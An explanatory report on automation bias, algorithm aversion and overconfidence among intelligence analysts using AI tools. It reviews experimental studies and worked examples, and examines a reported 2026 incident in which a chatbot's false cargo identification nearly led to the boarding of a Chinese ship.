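# Automation bias and human overconfidence in AI-assisted intelligence work

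## What it means to trust a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. Human overconfidence is the tendency to be surer of one's own judgement than its accuracy warrants. Both matter in intelligence work, where analysts have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help sort and interpret material. An analyst may accept a machine's wrong answer without checking it, or reject a right answer in favour of a worse one of her own. There is little evidence on how often either happens in national security. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that researchers have limited knowledge of how militaries actually interact with AI. Studies of working intelligence analysts are even scarcer.

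### From raw reporting to a finished assessment

About a fifth of the roughly 100,000 people in the US intelligence agencies are analysts, according to Fingar (2011) in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They include people who interpret photographs and intercepted signals, as well as specialists in foreign politics, economics and weapons. Fingar describes their job as making sense of information to give warning, reduce uncertainty and point out opportunities.

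The raw material comes from open sources, such as foreign newspapers and broadcasts, and from secret ones, such as listening devices and satellites. In the CIA's outline, a processing stage turns this material into reports, such as a translated document or a description of a satellite photograph. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes what the analyst does next. She has an "account", which may be as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as the habits of one terrorist leader. She keeps a list of open questions, searches for new reporting, and filters it, often by title or subject heading alone. She reads what is left and judges whether each item is new, whether it conflicts with other reports and, if so, which to believe. When she has something to report, she assembles the sources behind the finding, clears the draft with colleagues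 on neighbouring accounts and defends it through several layers of editing. Under time pressure she skips some of these steps.

A finished assessment must also state how sure the analyst is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets out the rules of analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to source, test and state their judgements, in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and express likelihood in fixed terms. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, and "very likely" 80 to 95. Analysts may also give a confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, which describes how good the grounds for the judgement are. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in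 the same sentence.

Analysts have found it hard to keep likelihood and confidence separate. A research paper from the National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019, gives an example with two invented countries. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and hold that judgement with moderate confidence, but it would be nonsense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and hold that judgement with low confidence. The paper also reports that agencies disagreed about what counts as "high" or "low" confidence because ODNI's directive had never defined the levels. Only the likelihood can readily be checked against events later. About 70 per cent of the things an analyst called 70 per cent likely should have happened.

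AI can assist at nearly every step of this work. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed tools to rank incoming reports by importance (triage), translate and summarise them, pick out patterns, and draft routine updates on conflict zones. The National Academies imagined a system that would write the first draft of a formal report once the analyst had chosen a working hypothesis. Those were proposals, but the US military already uses a large image-recognition system, the Maven Smart System, to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using it needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and in 2026 US Central Command reportedly used it extensively against Iran. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. All these tools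 are decision aids, meaning that they recommend a judgement, which a person then accepts or rejects.

### Two errors and four outcomes

Any recommendation is right or wrong, and the analyst either follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance on the machine | Under-reliance: a right answer lost |
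| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a wrong answer adopted | Correct reliance on oneself |

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that this requires people to tell good advice from bad and be willing to act on the difference. A general level of trust, whether high or low, cannot give them that ability.

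Experimenters usually have people answer a question alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree are scored, because a person who already agreed with the machine may not have relied on it. Relative AI-reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100 per cent on AI-reliance and zero on self-reliance, so neither score means much without the other.

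Kahn and colleagues reject the idea that trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little are ends of a single scale, where less of one must mean more of the other. Someone who accepts everything a machine offers cannot also be rejecting it, but someone without automation bias is not necessarily averse to machines. The same analyst can also make both errors, accepting a tool's wrong labels for ships she has never seen and dismissing its correct labels for ships she thinks she knows.

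Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the UK Post Office, where faulty accounting software, not an AI system, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. An omission error is missing something because the machine gave no alert. An analyst would make one if a triage tool placed a decisive cable at the bottom of her queue and she never opened it.

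Omission errors are the harder of the two to study. The usual experiment needs a first answer from the analyst and a visible disagreement with the tool, and an analyst who never saw the relevant cable has neither. The table above covers these errors only if a tool that flags nothing is treated as advising that nothing is there, and people seldom question whether the tool has missed something. Analysts faced a similar risk before AI. The National Academies note that filtering by subject heading fails when a report's author has described its contents badly.

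### Why people reject good advice

Under-reliance can have several causes, which writers often do not distinguish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, for example, mentions faith in one's ability to decide without advice, a low opinion of the system's advice, and algorithm aversion in a single sentence. Suppose a tool labels a photographed vehicle as a missile launcher, and an analyst rejects the label and wrongly calls the vehicle a fuel truck. An observer could not tell from the rejection alone why she made it.

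An analyst is overconfident when she is right less often than her stated confidence implies. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. Suppose that over a year she marks 100 judgements as 80 per cent certain. If about 80 prove right, she is well calibrated. If only 60 do, she is overconfident, and if 95 do, she is underconfident. (Confidence here means a probability, not the high, moderate or low rating in an intelligence report.) *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the number of answers a person thinks she got right minus the number she did get right. An analyst who got 70 answers out of 100 right but guesses 82 scores plus 12. Calibration differs from accuracy: someone who rates every yes-or-no answer at 50 per cent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but her answers are no better than chance. Overconfidence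 can occur without a machine, since it concerns only a person's own judgement and record.

The assumption of human superiority is the belief, held without comparing their records, that a person will judge better than a machine. A well-calibrated analyst can hold it. She may know that she is right 70 per cent of the time and still assume that software does worse. Software does do worse on some tasks, and her assumption is then correct by luck.

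Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. Kahn and colleagues define it more broadly, as rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgement, and add that it can occur even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The analyst with the fuel truck is averse under the broad definition whatever her reason, but applying the strict one requires finding out whether she knew the tool's record.

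Finally, she may give all advice, whether from people or machines, less weight than its accuracy deserves, which is called advice discounting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces its measurement to research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If she estimates 100 vehicles in a depot, is told 200 and settles on 130, the weight is 0.3. If her estimate and the advice were equally accurate, with unrelated errors, the best weight would be 0.5. If she also gives a colleague's estimate a weight of 0.3, her discounting isn't specific to the machine. To separate aversion from discounting, an experimenter has to tell some people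 that the advice comes from an algorithm and others that the same advice comes from a person.

### A thousand identifications

An example with invented figures shows how much harm these errors can do. An analyst and a tool each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a missile launcher. The analyst is right on 70 per cent and the tool on 85 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to be wrong on a question the analyst gets wrong than on any other. Both are right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 per cent of the questions, and the other combinations are calculated the same way.

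| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Analyst wrong | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The tool and the analyst agree on 640 images, of which they get 595 right and 45 wrong. The analyst's choice of whom to follow affects the score only on the other 360, where the tool is right on 255 and she is right on 105. She would get 850 right answers by always following the tool, 700 by always following her own judgment, and 955 by settling every disagreement correctly. The gain of 105 over always following the tool is the arithmetical case for keeping a person in the process.

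Each time she overrules the tool, she gains one right answer if it was wrong and loses one if it was right, so she can improve on it without perfect discernment as long as more than half of her overrulings are correct. That is harder than it looks, because an overruling chosen at random would be correct only 105 times in 360, or 29 per cent. If she overrules the tool 60 times, the total rises to 870 if 40 of those are correct and falls to 830 if only 20 are. If she tosses a coin over every disagreement, she can expect a total of 775, having rejected about 128 pieces of good advice and accepted about 52 pieces of bad advice. She improves on the tool by knowing which cases she reads better than it does, and an analyst with a lower overall record can still know that.

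It is generous to assume that the analyst and the tool err independently, because they look at the same image, and the haze or camouflage that defeats one may well defeat the other. Suppose their accuracies stay at 70 and 85 per cent, but both are wrong on 100 images instead of 45. They then disagree on 250 images, the tool is right on 200 of those, and the ceiling falls from 955 to 900. In the extreme case, the tool errs only where the analyst also errs. They disagree on 150 images, the tool is right on all of them, and the ceiling is 850, so the analyst can only do harm by overruling it. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. An answer they agree on is right 93 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, 87 per cent with 100 shared errors, and 82 per cent in the extreme case.

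So far a mistake has counted as a mistake, whichever way it went. Suppose now that 400 of the images do show launchers, that analyst and tool are each as accurate on launchers as on everything else, and that their errors are again independent. Four simple policies give these results:

| Policy | Launchers missed | False alarms | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 60 | 90 | 850 |
| Follow the analyst | 120 | 180 | 700 |
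| Report a launcher if either sees one | 18 | 243 | 739 |
| Report a launcher only if both see one | 162 | 27 | 811 |

Following the tool gives the highest total accuracy. But if a missed launcher does ten times the damage of a false alarm, following the tool causes 690 units of damage, while reporting whatever either the analyst or the tool sees causes 423. If a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss, perhaps because it could lead to a strike on a civilian vehicle, following the tool causes 960 units and requiring both to agree causes 432. An analyst who works by either of these rules will often reject correct advice, and anyone who simply counted outcomes would mark her down for under-reliance although her policy is sound. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, supports the general point. As the National Academies explain, a stricter or looser threshold changes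 the mix of errors but does not remove them.

The choice is harder when the target is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed launchers, a tool with the same accuracy would flag 8 or 9 of them along with about 149 images without launchers, so about 95% of its alerts would be false. The National Academies expect a similar result from any good system that looks for rare events, and warn that analysts might disregard two valuable connections listed among 100 spurious ones.

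### Why the analyst's problem is hard

The arithmetic above assumes that both accuracy rates are known. An intelligence analyst rarely knows either, partly because feedback comes late or never. A forecast about a foreign leader's intentions may take years to resolve, and some secrets never come out. A warning can also lead a government to act, and if the predicted attack then doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. ODNI requires agencies to review their products regularly, but accuracy is only one of nine tradecraft standards in those reviews. The ODNI directive also says that clear wording permits a check on accuracy only "when all necessary information is available". Without a record of outcomes, an analyst cannot calibrate her confidence or compare her accuracy with a tool's.

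Adversaries also deceive. ODNI requires analysts to consider possible denial and deception when they describe a source, and the National Academies include among an analyst's standing questions whether some reporting looks too good to be true. Deception makes the analyst's errors and the tool's errors less independent. A decoy launcher built well enough to fool a trained eye may also fool an image classifier, so agreement between analyst and tool is the weakest evidence in cases an opponent has prepared.

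Many intelligence questions also have no precedent. The National Academies borrow a scheme that divides intelligence problems into puzzles, mysteries and complexities. A puzzle has an answer that somebody could find, the answer to a mystery depends on events still to come, and a complexity involves many actors who respond to changing circumstances without repeating any established pattern. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, and a tool can build up a record on puzzles. But a tool's 85 per cent accuracy on past vehicles is little guide to how well it will predict a country's first coup. Measured success rates can also overstate how well a method handles hard cases. The National Academies report that forecasting methods with a success rate of 75 to 80 per cent are considered rather good, but that easy and moderate cases often account for the figure. Analysts most need to know whether to trust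 a tool on the hard cases, where neither they nor the tool have much of a record.

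## The experiments that first showed each error, and the causes proposed

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting questions whose answers they already know. Researchers did this in a flight simulator in the 1990s and in a forecasting task in the 2010s. Neither group tested intelligence analysts or anything that would now be called AI. The simulator displayed automated prompts on a screen, and the forecasting task used a statistical formula.

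### Prompts against instruments

Eighty university students took part in the simulator experiment, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka describes their tasks in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

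Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in either way, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other half flew with only the gauges and the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), where a miss meant pressing no button. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). The comparison shows that these misses, called omission errors, came from having the aid and not from general carelessness. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65 per cent), and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. These are commission errors. The table gives the average number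 of correct responses in each group.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore made the students more accurate overall: they responded correctly to about eleven more events when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. But the instruments were correct every time, so students could have avoided the extra errors and kept the benefit by using the aid as a reminder and checking it against the instruments.

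Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

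### Betting against the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read real data on former applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how successful each had later been compared with classmates. In the other two, people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

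The first study randomly divided its participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another made its own predictions and then saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten new applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38.

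The model won in all five studies. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's on the business school task and 90 to 97 per cent larger on the airline task. Yet in each of the four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Watching a person perform did not significantly reduce the choice of the person. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both records, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who knew nothing of its record. (In one airline study of 410 people that last difference was too small to rule out chance, but a repeat with 1,036 found it again.)

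Some people still chose the model after seeing it perform. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. In this group, 55 per cent of those who had seen the model perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

Whether this is algorithm aversion in the strict sense depends on whether seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate counts as knowing it. The participants who saw both records had that evidence, but in the first study they were about equally confident in the model and in themselves afterwards, so many had not concluded that the model was more accurate. Most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human.

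Overconfidence in oneself explains only part of why people avoid a model after seeing it err. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier by paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, participants grew more confident in their own predictions but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model. But in one study people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it.

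### Why people follow wrong advice

The oldest explanation is that following the machine saves effort. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. A student might do this by never looking at the gauge, or by looking at it but giving it less weight than the prompt.

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people fail to check other readings or see them but trust the computer more. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices, each time being told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly chose the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. Another 69 participants also showed no such preference in a similar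 scenario about a car. Because people who saw both readings weighed them sensibly, Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check.

This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The scenarios removed the joystick and the time pressure, and they supplied reliability figures that a real operator would have to learn or guess. The averages also hid differences between students in the aircraft scenario, where some consistently tended to favour the computer and others the gauges. In the simulator, the prompts usually recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed, so some students may simply have preferred doing something to doing nothing. The aircraft scenario could not test for that preference because both sources recommended shutting down an engine.

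People may also make less effort because they feel that the machine shares the job. Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka suggested that a computer can count as a member of the group. In her simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). But they answered that question after the flights, so the belief may have followed from the behaviour. In a further experiment, 48 crews of two made as many errors as 48 people flying alone. Reminding people of their responsibility may not help much. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments published since 2015, reports that Kupfer and colleagues (2023) stressed responsibility to people using an AI hiring tool, but this did not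 make them check its recommendations more thoroughly.

Another explanation concerns attention. A person with several things to monitor has a reason to look away from whatever a machine is already monitoring. Researchers call this lapse complacency, and some treat it as separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarised by Romeo and Conti, regard the two as overlapping results of the same attention and decision processes. On this view, failing to check a gauge can lead a person either to miss an alert or to follow a wrong instruction.

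Divided attention alone cannot explain the misses, because Skitka's unaided students had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing. The aid must have changed how people spent their attention. If it had freed them to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked better than the unaided students, but their tracking was not measurably better, and they rated the work as no easier. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Romeo and Conti draw on, reports that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task.

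Lyell and Coiera put more weight on mental load, especially the difficulty of verifying that the machine is right. A person can check a gauge at a glance but may have to go back over a patient's whole history to check a diagnosis. The harder a check is, the more likely people are to skip it or do it badly. Some later findings are consistent with this explanation. Cao and colleagues (2023), also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people with less time for a final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, though less so on tasks that needed spatial reasoning.

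Not all findings link a higher load to more errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed errors when the software gave no warning and also acted on false warnings, but harder tasks and interruptions did not increase either error, contrary to what the researchers expected. Romeo and Conti report that Sato and colleagues (2020) found operators under a high load still monitored an unreliable warning system effectively. Load probably matters most when it makes checking itself harder, as Lyell and Coiera's account would imply, and a busy person may still check if checking is easy.

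People may also defer to a computer as they would to an expert. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested this by labelling advice in a financial game as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Romeo and Conti report that participants relied more on the AI's advice, even when it contradicted other information they had. But people can follow a machine without thinking highly of it. Students in Skitka's experiment guessed that the aid's announcements and instructions were each right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they followed its mistakes. Radiologists in a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice lower when it came from an AI but still relied on it.

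In some experiments, automation may explain less of the error. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make employment decisions about teachers, with algorithmic advice. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, for instance about a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name, but did not defer to it generally. Romeo and Conti cite two further experiments that found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An analyst who accepts a wrong machine-generated report because it suits her hypothesis makes a commission error, but she might have accepted the same report from a colleague.

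### How greater accuracy can make failures worse

A system's good record gives people a reason to stop checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these readers with others who had seen a poor record first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the ten correct suggestions.

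Kahn and colleagues report that Lyell and Coiera found people make significantly more of these errors with an aid whose accuracy is constantly high than with one whose accuracy varies. Apart from any difference in average accuracy, people using the varying aid keep seeing that it can fail. According to Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it.

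An invented example shows how a rational analyst could produce this effect. Suppose she takes 5 minutes to check a tool's output, and each error she misses takes 100 minutes to fix. Checking saves time only if the chance of an error is above 5 per cent. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, she should therefore check everything. Over 1,000 outputs, this takes 5,000 minutes and catches all 100 errors, assuming her checks never fail. If the tool is right 96 per cent of the time, she should check nothing, because fixing the 40 errors she lets through takes 4,000 minutes, which is 1,000 fewer than checking every output would take.

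Her error rate when the tool fails has risen from zero to 100 per cent, and she accepts more errors in total, although the tool is better and her decision is sound. The decision stops being sound if she has misjudged how much time is at stake. For example, if an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, the same policy loses 40,000 minutes to save 5,000. Her reliance amounts to automation bias only if she has made such a misjudgment. In some jobs, not intervening is correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

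Two further effects can lead people to check a tool less than they should. Someone who checks less also finds fewer mistakes, so the tool can seem to be improving when it is not. Intelligence analysts are especially exposed to this because events may never show that they were wrong. A good tool's remaining errors are also likely to fall on difficult cases, where analysts are more likely to be wrong themselves and a quick check is less likely to help.

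### Why people reject good advice from a machine

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to people reacting more harshly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. In their first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. The corresponding ratings for their own predictions were 2.70 and 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance, even though their own mistakes were larger than the model's.

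High expectations may contribute. In the largest airline study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They expected to rank about 17 correctly themselves and got 2 right. A wish for perfect answers cannot be the whole reason, though, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to give a perfect answer. Beliefs about learning are a better candidate. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would give them grounds to forgive a person's error as temporary while treating the model's as permanent. Dietvorst and colleagues collected those ratings only to explore possible causes and did not test whether these beliefs drove the choice.

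Loss of control is a separate explanation. In the first experiments, participants had to use the model for every official prediction or for none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three later studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Intolerance of error cannot easily explain this, because a slight change leaves most of the model's errors in place. People may value having a say. They may also believe that their small correction improves the forecast, in which case overconfidence is again the cause.

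Professional identity could matter more to an intelligence analyst than to a student earning a few dollars. Someone who has spent years learning to judge a foreign army's intentions may feel that a tool that does the same job devalues her skill. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were readier to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggested that people may be more averse to an algorithm when it threatens to replace their own forecasts. This is only weak evidence, because it compares two separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), who found that people with expertise in a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result, and Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that people think less of a professional who consults an algorithm than of one who consults another person. An analyst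 might therefore reject a tool to protect her reputation even if she privately trusts it.

None of these studies measured identity itself, and experts differ from non-experts in other ways too. Romeo and Conti write that experts have fast, practised ways of making decisions, which usually work well but also make it harder for them to give up a belief. An expert may reject a machine's answer because her own method has just produced a different one.

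She also knows how she reached her own answer and usually can't see how the machine reached its. She remembers the shadow in the photograph that made her say "fuel truck", while the tool has supplied only a label. Her answer then seems better supported, regardless of how often she and the tool have been right. The same would be true if a colleague gave an opinion without reasons, so this account explains why people discount advice in general better than it explains a particular dislike of machines. Consistent with this account, Romeo and Conti report that people lose trust in systems they cannot understand. But explanations have not reliably led to better decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues foresaw part of this problem when they suggested that transparency might make people comfortable with a model, or might make it obvious that the model will sometimes be wrong.

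### What changes with language models

Most of these experiments used systems that gave a prompt, a number or a label, whereas a language model gives an analyst paragraphs of prose. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. There is little direct evidence on how this affects people, so the causes proposed for the earlier systems have to be considered separately.

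Of the proposed causes, saved effort and the difficulty of checking should apply most strongly to intelligence work. Skitka's students could detect a false prompt by glancing at a gauge that was always right. An analyst with a summary of forty cables has no such gauge and can be sure of the summary only by reading the cables, which is the work it was supposed to save her. A well-written summary also gives no sign that a decisive cable has been left out. Romeo and Conti report a related result from Matzen and colleagues (2024), whose participants had more trouble noticing a target that an AI had missed than a false alarm it had raised.

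People may now trust AI partly because of how it writes. In 2023 *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in infectious disease medicine, predicted that they would lead to both commission and omission errors, because users would easily overlook invented statements. There is now some evidence for the commission errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. That result does not prove that fluent writing caused the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes over-trust worse, but found no study that had tested the idea directly. A test would have to give people the same wrong answer in confident prose and in some plainer form.

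Language models also give reasons for their answers, so an analyst who could previously see only her own reasoning can now see the model's too. This may make her less likely to reject a correct answer and more likely to accept a wrong one. In earlier experiments that Romeo and Conti review, Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations strengthened people's trust in wrong advice, and Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations added to mental load. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested several explanation formats, and none made people significantly better at spotting wrong recommendations.

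One cause of under-trust is that people react harshly to machine errors, but only when they notice them. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more willingly when mistakes go unnoticed, and a plausible falsehood can go unnoticed for a long time. Analysts might therefore trust a language model too much for months and then abandon it after one embarrassing fabrication. Their distrust might also spread to other AI systems, since Duan and colleagues (2024), according to Romeo and Conti, found that people carry trust learned with one AI system over to the next, which they rarely do with human teammates.

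Loss of control should matter less, because an analyst can rewrite a draft or ask for another. The threat to professional identity may well grow, because a tool that drafts the assessment takes over the part of the work that the analyst signs, rather than a single step such as labeling vehicles.

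## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Unlike the experiments, the incident involved a working intelligence analyst and a language model. But the account relies on four unnamed sources and leaves out much of the information needed to explain the mistake.

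### What CNN's sources described

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

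The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so it is unclear what mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item that was not on the manifest, or it may have mistaken a real item with an innocent use for a weapons part. The second mistake is easy to make because some pumps, valves and high-strength metals are used in both ordinary industry and nuclear programmes. News reports call the error a "hallucination", the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a language model, but the term could describe either mistake. An analyst could catch an invented item by checking the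 manifest, but would need some knowledge of the goods to catch a misread one.

### How much is established

Some details have fewer than four sources. The table uses the count from Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
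| Aircraft were already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source (two in some retellings) |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not determine it |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | CNN could not determine it |

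Ynetnews attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, but Exame's *Erro de IA quase causou guerra entre EUA e China* (2026) also attributes them to two.

The four people "familiar with the incident" may have witnessed it or may only have heard the same briefing. The specific details, such as the command involved and the two separate uses of AI, suggest that at least one of them knew the episode well. Dozens of articles would not make the story more certain if they all retold CNN's. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, lists the episode based on a single report and uses the word "reportedly" in its entry.

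Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and RTP's *Alerta falso de IA quase levou Estados Unidos a intercetar navio chinês* reports that the US military did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. On the day the story appeared, President Trump barred several news organisations, including CNN, from the White House over what he called constant "fake news", but he did not say which reports he considered false. The investigation and congressional briefings mentioned in some articles concern F-35 parts that went astray on their way from Australia, not the ship.

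The background is much better documented than the event. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at all classification levels. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, the Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform. An analyst who used a chatbot on intelligence reporting that spring would have been doing what the department encouraged, which makes CNN's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

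### Where someone could have caught the mistake

The analyst had the first opportunity to catch the error. The intelligence about the manifest was at hand, and the analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with it, asked the Hawaii command that had supplied it, or shown the item to a specialist in nuclear technology. Checking the intercepts may have been harder, because the analyst would have had to search for them again if the chatbot did not identify the messages behind its conclusion. TechRadar notes that it remains unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

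Drafting the report was another chance to catch the error. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to decide what supports each statement, and may notice that nothing supports the central one. Using AI for the draft removes that chance. The second use of AI also started from the first one's answer, and nothing in a request to put a finding into the proper format prompts a model to check it.

The report may next have gone to colleagues and editors. Several of them normally review a finished assessment, but an urgent wartime report about one ship may not get that review. TechRadar found no information on which checks this report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

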